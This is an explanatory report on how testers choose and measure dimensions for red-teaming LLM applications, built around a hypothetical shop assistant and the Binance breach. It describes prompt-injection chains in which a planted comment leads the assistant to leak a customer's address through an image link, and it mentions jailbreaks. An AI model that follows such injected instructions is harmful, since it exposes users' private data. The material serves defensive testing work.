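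Testers can spot gaps more easily by combining two ways of organizing the dimensions, for instance in a table with harms as rows and parts of the system as columns. Each untested combination leaves an empty cell. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers of agents to treat such gaps as findings.

### How people make the lists

The OWASP ranking was originally based on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. Invicti reports that the community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

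Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database.

That explanation is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it. The count would also be low if prompt injection were rare, if victims failed to notice it, or if people classified incidents by the visible harm. Someone who had to give the leaked record a single label might well choose "sensitive information disclosure", and the injection would not be counted. To test OWASP's explanation, researchers could compare incident rates in products with strong and weak defences.

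Prompt injection's first place must depend partly on how OWASP converted votes and incidents into scores. If OWASP had averaged ranks using its published weights, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A category ranked second in both sources, as sensitive information disclosure seems to have been, would have scored 2 and taken first place. Small differences in rank are weak evidence about relative danger, and even weaker evidence about a particular product.

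Votes and incident counts miss different problems. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. Security engineer Advait Patel, quoted by ReversingLabs, says votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incidents reflect what has caused harm. Voters tend to miss dull or unfamiliar problems. Incident collections miss attacks that failed, that nobody noticed or that the owner kept private, and they contain little about new products. OWASP also excluded 1,075 incidents, or 14% of its collection, because they lacked detail, and these may differ from the rest.

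ATLAS also depends on good reports of attacks. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, a review of frameworks including ATLAS and several OWASP lists, identifies a lack of AI-specific threat intelligence.

Other lists come from research papers. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 272 studies of prompt security into three linked taxonomies of attacks, defences and model vulnerabilities. They first grouped the papers by type of study, type of input and attacker access with help from GPT-4.1, then reviewed them by hand and revised the categories over several rounds. They gave each method every label that applied, because a single dominant label would have hidden combinations.

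When they tested 20 attacks on 11 models, they also found that excluding a single method could reverse one category's apparent advantage over another. A category's average partly reflects which attacks researchers happened to invent and which of these someone chose to run, so it would be risky to conclude from it that one dimension is more dangerous than another.

Literature surveys also reflect researchers' interests, and researchers write more about new jailbreaks than about outdated software libraries. Deniz and colleagues drew their nine services from dimensions common in earlier frameworks, including HELM, TrustLLM, DecodingTrust and TrustEval. This makes the services familiar and easy to compare with older work, but a problem missing from all the earlier frameworks could easily be missing from the nine services too.

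Evaluators can also start from a diagram of the system and ask what could go wrong in each part. Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas, and the OWASP Testing Guide uses a closely related division for its layers, as Practical DevSecOps explains. This approach can reveal a weak component before anyone has attacked it, but it is less good at finding failures that arise between components. In the shop's assistant, the search found the relevant form, the database returned the record the model requested, and the email tool delivered the message. Each part worked, so testing them one at a time could have missed the leak. The method also depends on the diagram, which may leave out an old database connection or staff habits.

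No single method makes up for the weaknesses of the others, so a list is more convincing when it draws on several, especially if its makers publish the disagreements. OWASP's 2026 edition is better in this respect than its predecessors, although incidents carry only a quarter of the weight.

### Are FRAME's domains complete and independent?

FRAME comes with much stronger claims than the other lists. *Infrastructure for Comprehensive Model Evaluation in Adversarial Settings* divides vulnerabilities into five domains: linguistic processing, contextual interpretation, system boundaries, functional execution, and translation between forms such as text and images. The paper claims that these domains are derived from first principles and cover every vulnerability of every language model, including those that nobody has discovered. It also describes the domains as independent, with attacks in one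 fundamentally different from attacks in the others.

The text contains evidence that its list is incomplete. It divides the five domains into 15 categories and 75 techniques. None of their names refers to poisoned training data, supply chain tampering or model theft, although all three appear later in the text, in a table of OWASP risks. Each domain also has exactly three categories, and each category exactly five techniques, which suggests that the list was built to fit a template rather than from observations of how models fail.

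The claim that the domains are independent is also weak. Attacks that confuse the model about delimiters, the marks that separate one part of an input from another, appear under both linguistic processing and system boundaries. Independence is also hard to reconcile with FRAME's claim that every improvement necessarily creates a weakness elsewhere, because a change in one domain would then always affect another.

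Even if the group uses "independent" to mean only different in kind, the overlap between the delimiter attacks still counts against the claim. AISecForge also doesn't use the five domains for its own tests. System prompt extraction is one of AISecForge's six dimensions, but only one of the 75 techniques in FRAME.

Evidence that the list is complete would have to come from vulnerabilities that were not used to design it. The group could fix its definitions, then collect vulnerabilities reported afterwards and ask several people to sort them separately, with "none of these" as an option. If 300 new vulnerabilities all fitted, the true share that fit no category would probably be below about 1%, using the common approximation of 3 divided by the number of cases. This would apply only to vulnerabilities like those sampled. The sorters would also need to agree, because any vulnerability can be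 made to fit a vague category.

Each meaning of "independent" requires different evidence. If the domains are different in kind, people sorting vulnerabilities should usually put each one in a single domain. If the domains are statistically independent, a system's score in one should not help predict its score in another. Checking this requires results from many systems, such as the more than 120 models that Deniz and colleagues compared on their own dimensions.

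To test the claim that every improvement creates a new weakness, testers would strengthen one domain of a system, retest all five, and compare the results with those from an unchanged copy. Because the claim includes the word "necessarily", a single repair that weakened no other domain would refute it. Replacing the outdated video component that Microsoft's team found seems a likely example, since it is hard to see why a newer version would make the model easier to jailbreak.

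### What happens to old results when a list changes

AISecForge numbers its versions the way software does. A fundamental change to the dimensions or principles produces a new major version, new testing methods produce a minor version, and corrections produce a patch. It is now at version 1.0.0. Adding a dimension for customer data would probably take it to 2.0.0, while a new way of testing multi-turn attacks would take it to 1.1.0. Two reports based on the same major version should therefore have the same basic dimensions, but their tests may differ.

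OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so a code's meaning can change when the ranking does. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. FRAME still uses the 2023 codes. If a tester had filed the leaked record under LLM06 in 2023, a reader using the current list might think the shop had a problem with running costs. Including the year in the code, as in LLM06:2026, avoids this confusion. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition has an appendix that links its risks to named versions of nine other frameworks.

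NIST puts the year in the document number of Vassilev and colleagues' report. It updated and restructured the section on generative AI for the 2025 edition, so a category from the previous edition may have moved. NIST also uploaded a corrected copy of the 2025 edition in April 2025, a month after publication, and noted a further error on the publication page in June. A careful evaluation report therefore gives the date of the copy the testers used.

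The effect on old results depends on the kind of change.

| Change to the list | Example | What an old result still tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A dimension moves | Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in 2026 | The same as before, under a new code |
| A dimension becomes wider | System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure | Whether the system prompt leaked, but nothing about tool descriptions or other hidden material |
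| A dimension absorbs a related problem | Data and model poisoning took in attacks on fine-tuning in 2026 | The result for the part that the team tested |
| A new dimension appears | Vector and embedding weaknesses joined the list in 2025 | Usually nothing, so the new dimension counts as untested |
| A dimension disappears | Model theft left the list in 2025 | The same as before, under the old name |
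| A dimension splits | Data leakage becomes leakage from training data and leakage from documents | Whatever the records of individual attempts allow |

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the removal of model theft and the additions in 2025. A weakness can remain after its category is removed. The 2026 edition puts copying a model through heavy use under unbounded consumption, so testers need to look there for a comparison with an old result on model theft.

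Testers should keep a record of every attempt so that they can recalculate old results when a dimension is split. Suppose an old report lists 12 successful leaks in 200 attempts, or 6%. According to the records, 150 attempts targeted retrieved documents and 50 targeted training data, and all 12 leaks came from documents. The separate rates are therefore 8% for documents and 0% for training data. With only the total, the team could not calculate either rate and would have to repeat the tests.

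A score can also change when the dimensions stay the same but the tests within them change. Deniz and colleagues calculate the score for each service as the average of its tests, and the hallucination service has seven. If a model averages 80 on these and scores 40 on a new eighth test, its score for the service falls to 75, although the model has not changed. To compare scores fairly over time, a team can use only the tests that both versions of the test list share. It can also run both versions once on the same system to see how much of the difference comes from the list.

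## How are dimensions chosen for a particular system?

The published lists are too long for most teams to test in full, and many of their entries don't apply to a given product. In the first of its five implementation notes, AISecForge advises testers to identify the dimensions most relevant to the system under test, but the note gives no method for doing so.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, describes two ways to choose dimensions. Testers can rate each risk on a comprehensive list for their product, or they can start from what matters to the organisation and the people its product affects. IMDA finds that using a list is more reassuring when the stakes are high. The second approach is often faster, but the team may have to justify its choices later.

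Long lists also have practical problems. Shostack + Friends, a threat-modelling consultancy, reports that engineers who spend an afternoon on a catalogue of AI threats keep finding things they already knew, and lose interest. This is one firm's experience with its clients, not a study. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) also argues for starting from the assets that need protection, and not from individual attacks. The drawback is that a team can only write down the dangers it thinks of. It therefore makes sense to start from the product and use the lists afterwards to catch what the team forgot. This takes eight steps:

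1. Describe the system under test.
2. List what is worth protecting.
3. Mark every point where untrusted text enters and every action the system can take.
4. Name the attackers.
5. Strike out the dimensions that cannot apply.
6. Rank the rest by likelihood and consequence.
7. Set a depth of testing for each.
8. Record every omission and the reason for it.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) covers similar material in the first three of its eight phases, which are planning, reconnaissance and attack surface mapping. The other five are exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP's AI Testing Guide also has a chapter on threat modelling before its 32 tests, and one section of that chapter maps OWASP's threats onto a system's architecture.

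### Describing the system and what it protects

A hypothetical online shop has 60,000 customers and a support assistant on its website. The assistant chats with logged-in customers, in text only. It searches help articles, reads the customer's record and can issue refunds of up to £100, always to the card that paid for the order. For larger refunds, it writes a summary for an employee, who decides. The shop rents the model from an outside provider and has never trained or fine-tuned it.

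Nearly every detail in this description affects which dimensions the team tests. If customers could upload photographs of damaged goods, for example, the team would have to test attacks hidden in images.

The testers should check the description against the real system. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, says that in the manual's reconnaissance phase testers gather information about the target's design, behaviour and defences, for instance by inferring the type of model from how it refuses unsafe requests. Suppose the developer has told the team that staff write all the help articles, but the testers find that the search index also contains customers' comments on the articles. Any customer can therefore put text in front of the model while it is helping someone else.

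The next step is to list what an attacker could take or damage. For the shop, this includes the refund money, the customer records, and the trust customers place in the assistant's answers. The system prompt is less valuable because it contains no passwords. IMDA points out that a product can harm people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor uses a diagnosis tool.

IMDA describes how CREX, a start-up whose software writes carbon reports for hotels, went through this exercise. CREX began with how people would use the product to turn invoices and electricity bills into emissions estimates. It mainly wanted the reports to be accurate enough for clients and auditors to trust. From this it identified three risks: wrong figures, leaks of clients' data, and someone manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions. A standard list would probably have included manipulation, but only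 under a general heading such as prompt injection.

### The ways in, the actions and the attackers

For agents, OWASP's guide to AI security testing asks testers to list every tool, data source and outside input before they begin, along with the trust boundaries between them. A trust boundary is a point where information passes between parts of the system that different people control. In the shop's assistant, untrusted text enters in three places:

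- Customers type messages in the chat.
- They post comments under help articles.
- They write delivery notes, which the shop stores in their records.

The assistant's obvious actions are searching, reading a record, issuing a refund and writing to an employee, but displaying a reply is also an action. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that an attacker can manipulate a model into including a link to an image on the attacker's server, with private data in the URL. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker.

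The shop's assistant has no email tool, but it can still send data out if the chat window loads images from any address. The Exchange gives the example of a system in which indirect prompt injection remains theoretical, because the owner only worries about leaks and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. A tester who looked only at the shop's list of tools might miss the image loading and conclude that its assistant was such a system.

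The Exchange calls the combination of manipulated behaviour, access to sensitive data and a way to send it out the "lethal trifecta". The shop's assistant has all three. An attacker posts a comment with a hidden instruction, another customer asks a question that brings up the comment, and the model reads that customer's record and puts the address into an image link. The database allows the read because the record belongs to the logged-in customer.

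The team then identifies potential attackers. The Exchange suggests considering their number, motive, access, skill, budget and risk of getting caught. In its example, a patient who submits a picture of a skin condition for diagnosis usually has nothing to gain from a wrong answer, but could gain from one if a restaurant might have to pay compensation for a faked condition.

The shop faces at least three kinds of attacker. A dishonest customer wants a refund and needs only the chat. A data thief opens an account to post comments that will be pulled into other customers' conversations. An intruder who has taken over an employee's computer might be able to call the shop's tools directly, without going through the model. Intruders may be rare, but No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* warns that criminals will spend as much time as they need on a target, and attackers working for a state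 will work on one full time.

### Striking out what cannot apply

The Exchange provides questions for this step, including who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system adds data to the model's input, and whether the output can trigger actions. For example, if the supplier trains the model, the customer doesn't need to test its own training data for poisoning, but does need some assurance that the supplier's model is sound.

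The shop's team can sort the 32 tests in OWASP's AI Testing Guide with these questions.

| Decision | Tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test (12) | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leak, runtime exfiltration, unsafe outputs, agentic behaviour limits, plugin boundary violations, capability misuse, evasion attacks, prompt disclosure, embedding manipulation, resource exhaustion | One of the named attackers could attempt each of these |
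| Check the provider's documents (2) | Supply chain tampering, input leakage | The provider supplies the model and receives customers' messages in readable form |
| Leave to the provider (2) | Runtime model poisoning, model extraction | The provider runs the model, and a copied model would be the provider's loss |
| Strike out (6) | Training data exposure, poisoned training sets, fine-tuning poisoning, development-time model theft, membership inference, inversion attacks | The shop does not train a model |
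| Pass to another evaluation (10) | Content bias, hallucinations, toxic output, over-reliance, explainability, dataset diversity, harmful content in data, data minimisation and consent, robustness to new data, goal alignment | These problems can occur without an attacker |

The team should keep the test for evasion attacks, which fool a model with misleading data instead of instructions. The Exchange associates these attacks with classification tasks such as spam detection, and deciding whether a customer deserves a refund is also a kind of classification. A customer can fool the model by lying about a broken kettle, without using prompt injection.

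Striking out training data exposure also doesn't remove the risk of leaks. The Exchange advises owners to ask the same questions about any data the system adds to the model's input as they would about training data. This includes the shop's customer records, which come under sensitive data leak.

Checking a second list helps to catch omissions. AISecForge, for example, includes dimensions for multi-turn and multimodal attacks. The shop's team can leave out multimodal attacks because the assistant accepts only text. Multi-turn attacks apply, since customers can hold long conversations with it.

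At this stage, the team should exclude a dimension only because of a fact that someone else could check, such as that the system does not accept image uploads. A belief that no one would bother with an attack is a judgement about likelihood, which the team should leave for the next step.

### Ranking the rest and setting the depth

IMDA lists factors that make a risk more severe, including effects on health or people's life chances, vulnerable users, exposure to the public, and connections to other systems through which an attack could spread. A risk is more likely if the product accepts open-ended input, acts without human oversight, or produces too much output for anyone to review properly. For agents, OWASP's security testing guide adds how much the agent can do on its own, whether an attack persists into later sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

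A rough calculation can make the ranking less arbitrary. Suppose that a refund trick and a malicious comment each work in one conversation out of 20. If 200 customers try the refund trick, about ten will succeed, costing the shop at most £1,000. If 200 customers a day ask questions that bring up the comment, the thief will get data from about ten records a day, or 300 a month. The shop can cap its daily refunds, but it cannot recall a leaked address. The comment should therefore rank higher, even though far fewer people would think of posting it.

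Many organisations score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply them. This can rank a rare but severe attack below a likelier but minor one. An attack with a likelihood of 1 and a consequence of 5 scores 5, while one with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 scores 6. OWASP's security testing guide warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes because testers seldom observe them. A simple safeguard is to give every attack with the highest consequence score at least standard testing, whatever its total score.

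IMDA describes the extent of testing in terms of breadth, which is the range of topics and types of input, and depth, which includes repeated runs and subtle variations. The shop's team could define three levels:

- **Light:** a small fixed set of known attacks. IMDA recommends simple tests of this sort even for risks that seem immaterial.
- **Standard:** a larger set adapted to the product, with repeated runs and both single messages and long conversations. OWASP's security testing guide treats these separately because resisting one message does not predict how a system will behave over a whole session.
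- **Deep:** the standard tests, plus free exploration by skilled people and checks of the controls outside the model.

How many attempts each level needs depends on the attack budget, meaning the time, money and access allowed to the simulated attacker.

The order of the tests matters too. AISecForge advises running baseline tests first, then moving from basic attacks to more sophisticated ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly has testers try individual prompts before they attack the entire system. OWASP's security testing guide recommends confirming that the controls work under normal conditions before attempting any attacks. Otherwise, when an attack succeeds, the team can't tell whether it defeated a control or the control never worked.

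A quick check can sometimes settle how much testing a dimension needs. The shop's team could call the record tool directly, without the model, and request 20 other customers' records while logged in as a test customer. If the tool returns any of them, the shop has a serious flaw however well the model resists manipulation. If the tool rejects every request, persuading the model in chat to fetch someone else's record is unlikely to work, so that attack needs less testing. The check does not cover the malicious comment, because that comment makes the assistant read the record of the customer it is already serving.

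### The coverage table

The team can now draw up a coverage table, with dimensions as rows and parts of the system as columns. Prompt injection doesn't have its own row here because it is a route to the other harms, and a separate row would count those harms twice. The chat column covers direct injection, and the columns for comments and notes cover indirect injection.

| Dimension | Chat messages | Comments in help search | Notes in customer records | Tools called without the model |
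|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leak | Standard | Deep | Light | Deep |
| Wrongful refund | Deep | Light | Standard | Deep |
| Harmful or misleading reply | Light | Standard | Not tested | Cannot apply |
| Exposed system prompt | Light | Not tested | Not tested | Cannot apply |
| Exhausted service | Light | Not tested | Not tested | Light |

The reasons matter as much as the entries, since a reader who disagrees with a reason will know which entry to question.

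| Dimension | Reasons for deep and standard tests | Reasons for light tests and omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data leak | A comment can reach many customers, and the chat window may send their data out. Direct calls show whether the record tool refuses requests for other people's records. If it doesn't, the chat tests become deep as well. | The assistant reads a note only when it serves the customer who wrote it |
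| Wrongful refund | Every customer can try this in chat and would keep the money. A note could mislead the assistant or the employee who reads its summary. Direct calls show whether the software enforces the £100 limit. | A comment could trigger refunds for other customers, but its author would gain nothing |
| Harmful or misleading reply | A comment could make the assistant send customers to a fake payment page | Someone who coaxes an offensive reply out of the chat mainly embarrasses the shop. A note would affect only its author, and a direct tool call displays no reply. |
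| Exposed system prompt | None | The prompt contains no passwords. An attacker can ask for it in chat, so comments and notes offer no advantage, and the tools do not hold it. |
| Exhausted service | None | Staff can answer customers by email during an outage. The shop limits the length of comments and notes, so chat and direct calls are the easier ways to overload the service. |

The team will test 13 of the 20 combinations and has chosen not to test five. The other two cannot apply. Since gaps count as findings, the report should list the five omissions alongside the weaknesses. Under OWASP's security testing guide, testers should also set minimum coverage in advance, including the number of documents or other items they will test. The team should therefore define "deep" in writing before the first attack.

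AISecForge's final note recommends looking for security issues that span several dimensions. The coverage table can hide these because each cell suggests a separate test. The malicious comment involves the help search, the customer record and the chat window, so someone has to test the whole chain. Testers should put the comment into the real search index rather than paste it into the model's input. As OWASP explains, this shows whether the search failed to find the text or the model received it and ignored it. Testers should also write some comments that are only loosely related to customers' questions, since a search can bring up unexpected material.

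Each omission needs a condition for reopening it. For example, if the shop starts to accept photographs, multimodal attacks come back into scope. OWASP advises testers who remove attacks because the owner would accept the risk to keep them aside in case the context or the owner's tolerance changes. The company's risk register is a sensible place to record them, since many organisations already use one to track the severity, owner and status of each risk.

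### An open-weight model and a coding agent

The procedure gives quite different results for other systems. The publisher of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, might evaluate it without tools or document search. A coding agent, by contrast, reads a company's source code, searches the web, installs software packages and runs commands.

| Dimension | Support assistant | Open-weight model with no tools | Coding agent |
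|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies and jailbreaks | Light in chat | Deep, since text is all it produces | Standard, including requests for malicious code |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deep for comments | Light, for text that a user pastes in | Deep for code, web pages and error messages |
| Data leak | Deep for customer records | Standard for training data | Deep for passwords and source code |
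| Misuse of tools | Deep for refunds | Cannot apply | Deep for commands that delete or publish |
| Poisoning and tampering | Provider's documents | Deep, since the publisher trains the model | Deep for the packages it installs |
| Exposed system prompt | Light | Cannot apply, since users write their own | Light |

Several dimensions no longer apply to the open-weight model, but others are added. Its publisher has to test for poisoned training data, which the shop could leave to its provider. Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it, and IMDA notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The publisher should therefore test the model both as released and after some fine-tuning. A company that downloads and runs the model would need another table because, according to the Exchange, whoever runs a model has to consider attackers who alter the deployed copy.

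For the coding agent, many of the deep tests concern what it can access. Some of its actions are irreversible, such as deleting a database, and a malicious instruction saved in a project file could influence later sessions. Human approval also needs testing, and OWASP suggests checking whether urgent wording, confusion or a long run of requests can get a person to approve something they would normally refuse. If the agent passes work to other agents, the messages between them need a column too.

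### Would this method have covered the Binance breach?

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools contributed to the theft. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes the attack, based on Binance's preliminary incident report. The FBI attributed the attack to North Korea.

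In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September, attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. For the interview, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

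On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' devices, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), or their wallets, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Devices seem more likely, because the attackers then found a token on one engineer's computer that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script and move the money.

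Binance's report refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", but the published accounts do not explain what the tool did or how the attackers abused it. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in the tool, but none of the statements it quotes from Binance does. There are at least three possibilities, and each falls under a different dimension:

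- The tool worked as designed, and the attackers used the second engineer's access to give it commands. This would be a case of excessive agency or privilege abuse. The relevant OWASP tests are those for agentic behaviour limits and capability misuse.
- The attackers planted instructions that the tool followed when it was working for other engineers. This would be indirect prompt injection.
- The tool had an ordinary software flaw, such as a missing access check. A penetration test would be the best way to find it.

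A team that chose its dimensions by attack technique could therefore have picked the wrong one. A coverage table with harms as rows would have been more robust, because a row such as "takes control of another employee's computer" would cover all three possibilities, as long as the team also called the tool's functions directly.

It is harder to say whether a reasonable scope would have included the tool. In IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, it suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could be less of a concern because the chatbot is internal. A team that applied the same reasoning to Binance's tool would have given it low priority. IMDA's advice to run simple tests even on minor risks might not have helped, because a small set of known prompts would be unlikely to reveal that one employee could use the tool to reach another's computer.

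Other parts of the guidance lead to the opposite conclusion. IMDA also counts connections to other systems as a reason to treat a risk as severe. Anyone listing Binance's assets would have started with the wallets and soon reached the engineers who maintained them. Binance also had good reason to expect attackers inside its network. It reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many of which involved fake interviews or malicious developer tools. It also knew that the June attack had exposed information about the wallet team. By September, the threat model for any internal tool that could affect other computers should have included an attacker who controls an employee's computer.

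A reasonable scope would therefore probably have included the tool, although this is easier to see in hindsight. A large company may have dozens of internal AI tools with similar connections, and Binance's team would not have known which one mattered. The published accounts don't mention whether Binance had tested this tool.

Testing the tool might not have prevented the theft either. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, says the other steps did not require a language model. They relied on a tampered package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. If the AI tool had been blocked, the attackers would still have controlled an engineer's computer and could have looked for another route.

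Internal tools are meant for employees, but attackers can take over an employee's account. The incident therefore suggests changing the procedure so that testers rank an internal tool by what someone with a stolen account could do with it. Binance says it has since taken measures to protect its internal AI tools and access controls, and it plans further independent security reviews.

### Can a developer leave out its own weak points?

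Any procedure for narrowing the scope lets a developer avoid embarrassing results. A developer who knows that the refund tool is weak could declare it out of scope and publish excellent results for everything else. Each exclusion might have a plausible reason, and readers could not tell whether the developer was being prudent or hiding a weakness.

Part of a system can escape testing before anyone strikes out a dimension. If the shop describes its assistant as searching "help articles" and doesn't mention the comments, the coverage table never includes a column for comments, and nobody has to justify leaving it out. This makes a dishonest description more dangerous than a dishonest exclusion. An honest mistake in the description would have the same effect.

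Outside review is one remedy. A reviewer who can inspect the search index, the tool permissions and the system prompt can compare the description with the real system. OWASP publishes criteria for evaluating companies that offer AI red teaming, which should make it easier to find a competent reviewer. However, the developer usually chooses and pays the reviewer, and can limit what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who saw only the developer's documents would probably have missed the comments.

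A compulsory minimum set of tests would prevent some omissions. It could start with IMDA's five risks: hallucination, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. But a fixed list would be too long for some products and would miss the main danger in others. IMDA's kit mainly covers applications that generate text and leaves agents to future versions, so none of its five risks specifically concerns wrongful refunds. A fixed list also encourages developers to prepare for the listed tests.

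Setting a minimum for the coverage table itself may work better. Every input an outsider can influence would need a column, and every action the system can take would need to appear under at least one dimension. The developer could leave a cell untested but would have to show the gap. This rule would work for both a chatbot and a coding agent, although someone still has to verify that the columns are complete.

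Publishing the list of exclusions takes the least effort of the three remedies. A customer who reads that the shop did not test comments can ask why, and so can a journalist after a breach. Attackers can also use the list to decide where to look, though this gives away little for something as visible as a comment section. For a hidden weakness, the developer could give the details only to a reviewer, as with attack texts. Publication helps only if someone reads the list, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a vague entry such as "some integrations".

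IMDA advises organisations to set their pass marks before testing, and they should set the scope then too. If the team drops the refund tool on the third day of testing, the report should mention the change and include the results from the first two days.

An outside reviewer could also test a few of the excluded cells, chosen at random. If a developer has left 12 cells untested and three of them have serious weaknesses, a reviewer who picks four at random has about a 75% chance of including at least one of the three. The chance of finding a weakness is lower, because the reviewer's tests might miss it. But the developer cannot know which cells the reviewer will pick, so excluding a cell to hide a weakness becomes riskier. Testing four cells would take much less work than testing all 12, and the reviewer could pick more for products that handle money or medical records.

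## How does a dimension become a test and a number?

The shop's team has decided to test in depth whether comments in the help search can make its assistant leak customer data. So far, "customer data leak" is only a row in a table. To turn it into a number, the team has to define a leak, write test cases, choose a judge and decide how to calculate the rate. A poor choice at any step can produce a precise-looking figure for something the team did not mean to measure.

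### What counts as a leak?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. It is often weak because the thing being measured has no settled definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. These figures imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had an uncontested definition. Definitions of qualities such as "harmlessness" were often contested.

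These benchmarks covered all kinds of ability, including reasoning and writing code, so the figures don't describe security tests in particular. The team's categorization of the articles was also fairly rough. Agreement on articles reviewed twice averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a security term such as "customer data leak" has much the same problem as "harmlessness", because people agree that leaks are bad but disagree about borderline cases.

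The shop's team could start by defining a leak as any case in which a contact detail or order detail from a customer's record reaches anyone except that customer and the shop's staff, in a form the recipient could read or decode. Testing the definition on some borderline cases shows whether it is precise enough.

| Case | Leak? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant puts a customer's address in an image link, and the browser loads the image | Yes | The address reaches the attacker's server |
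| The assistant writes the same link, but the browser blocks the image | No, but the team records a near miss | The address never leaves the customer's screen |
| The link contains the address spelled backwards | Yes | The attacker can decode it |
| The assistant confirms a stranger's guess at a customer's postcode | Yes | The stranger now knows a contact detail |
| A customer's partner uses the customer's account to ask for a delivery date | No | The shop treats whoever is logged in as the customer |

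The last case requires changing the definition because the partner is not the customer. Finding this out now can prevent an argument after the results are in.

The definition also has to specify where the data is. The team's version covers customer records that the assistant reads through its record tool. It does not cover the chat logs or the provider's training data, so the report should list both as untested.

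Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a broad concept separately. The team could therefore report separate rates for contact details and order details, because a thief can do more harm with a home address than with a purchase date.

### Goals, conditions and success

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model with three parts, which they developed for jailbreaks but consider useful for other kinds of testing too.

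| Part | What it specifies | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria, s | The outcomes that count as success | The definition of a leak |
| Goal distribution, D | What attackers try to achieve, and how common each goal is | Getting one type of detail from a customer who asks about one topic, with topics weighted by how often customers ask about them |
| Conditions, C | The attacker's access, knowledge and resources, and other constraints | An ordinary account, comments of up to 500 characters, and no sight of the system prompt |

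Together, the three parts define α, the probability that the attacker achieves a goal drawn at random from D under the conditions C, where s defines what counts as success. The team can't observe α directly, so it tries a limited number of goals, has a judge decide the outcomes, and uses the attack success rate as an estimate. The test set stands in for D and the judge stands in for s, and either may be a poor substitute.

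Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because testers usually count the goals an attacker achieved, not the individual attacks that worked. The difference matters a great deal when the attacker gets more than one try.

A tester can define undesirable behaviour precisely, measure it almost perfectly and still learn nothing about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines it as any reply containing the word "hibiscus".

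Their framework leads to two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying probabilities to be the same kind of thing, so that comparing them would answer the question. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to be a sound measurement of its own probability. Using an identical procedure on both systems guarantees neither condition. For example, if one system's developer has trained it on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in both systems. The procedures can sometimes differ, as long as both tests use the same definition of success.

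### Writing the test cases

The team draws 100 goals from D. One goal might be to get the phone number of a customer who asks how to return a kettle. For each goal, the team writes a comment containing a hidden instruction and adds it to the real search index. The team also invents a customer whose record contains details that appear nowhere else, and writes a question from that customer that should make the search return the comment.

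Collecting 100 malicious comments from published datasets would be easier, but the resulting rate would apply to attacks that other people had published, few of which were probably written with kettles in mind. Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of benchmarks took some of their material from whatever data was easy to get.

The team should then check that success in each test case would really be a leak. Chouldechova and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a study by Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak. This could be because many of the requests were harmless or because the models were very unsafe. Reading the requests supports the first explanation. For example, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

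Ten of the requests concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be clearly acceptable in two. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, without giving it enough information to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeated OpenAI's rules. The shop's team would make the same mistake if it asked the assistant whether staff can look up other customers' orders and counted "yes" as a leak.

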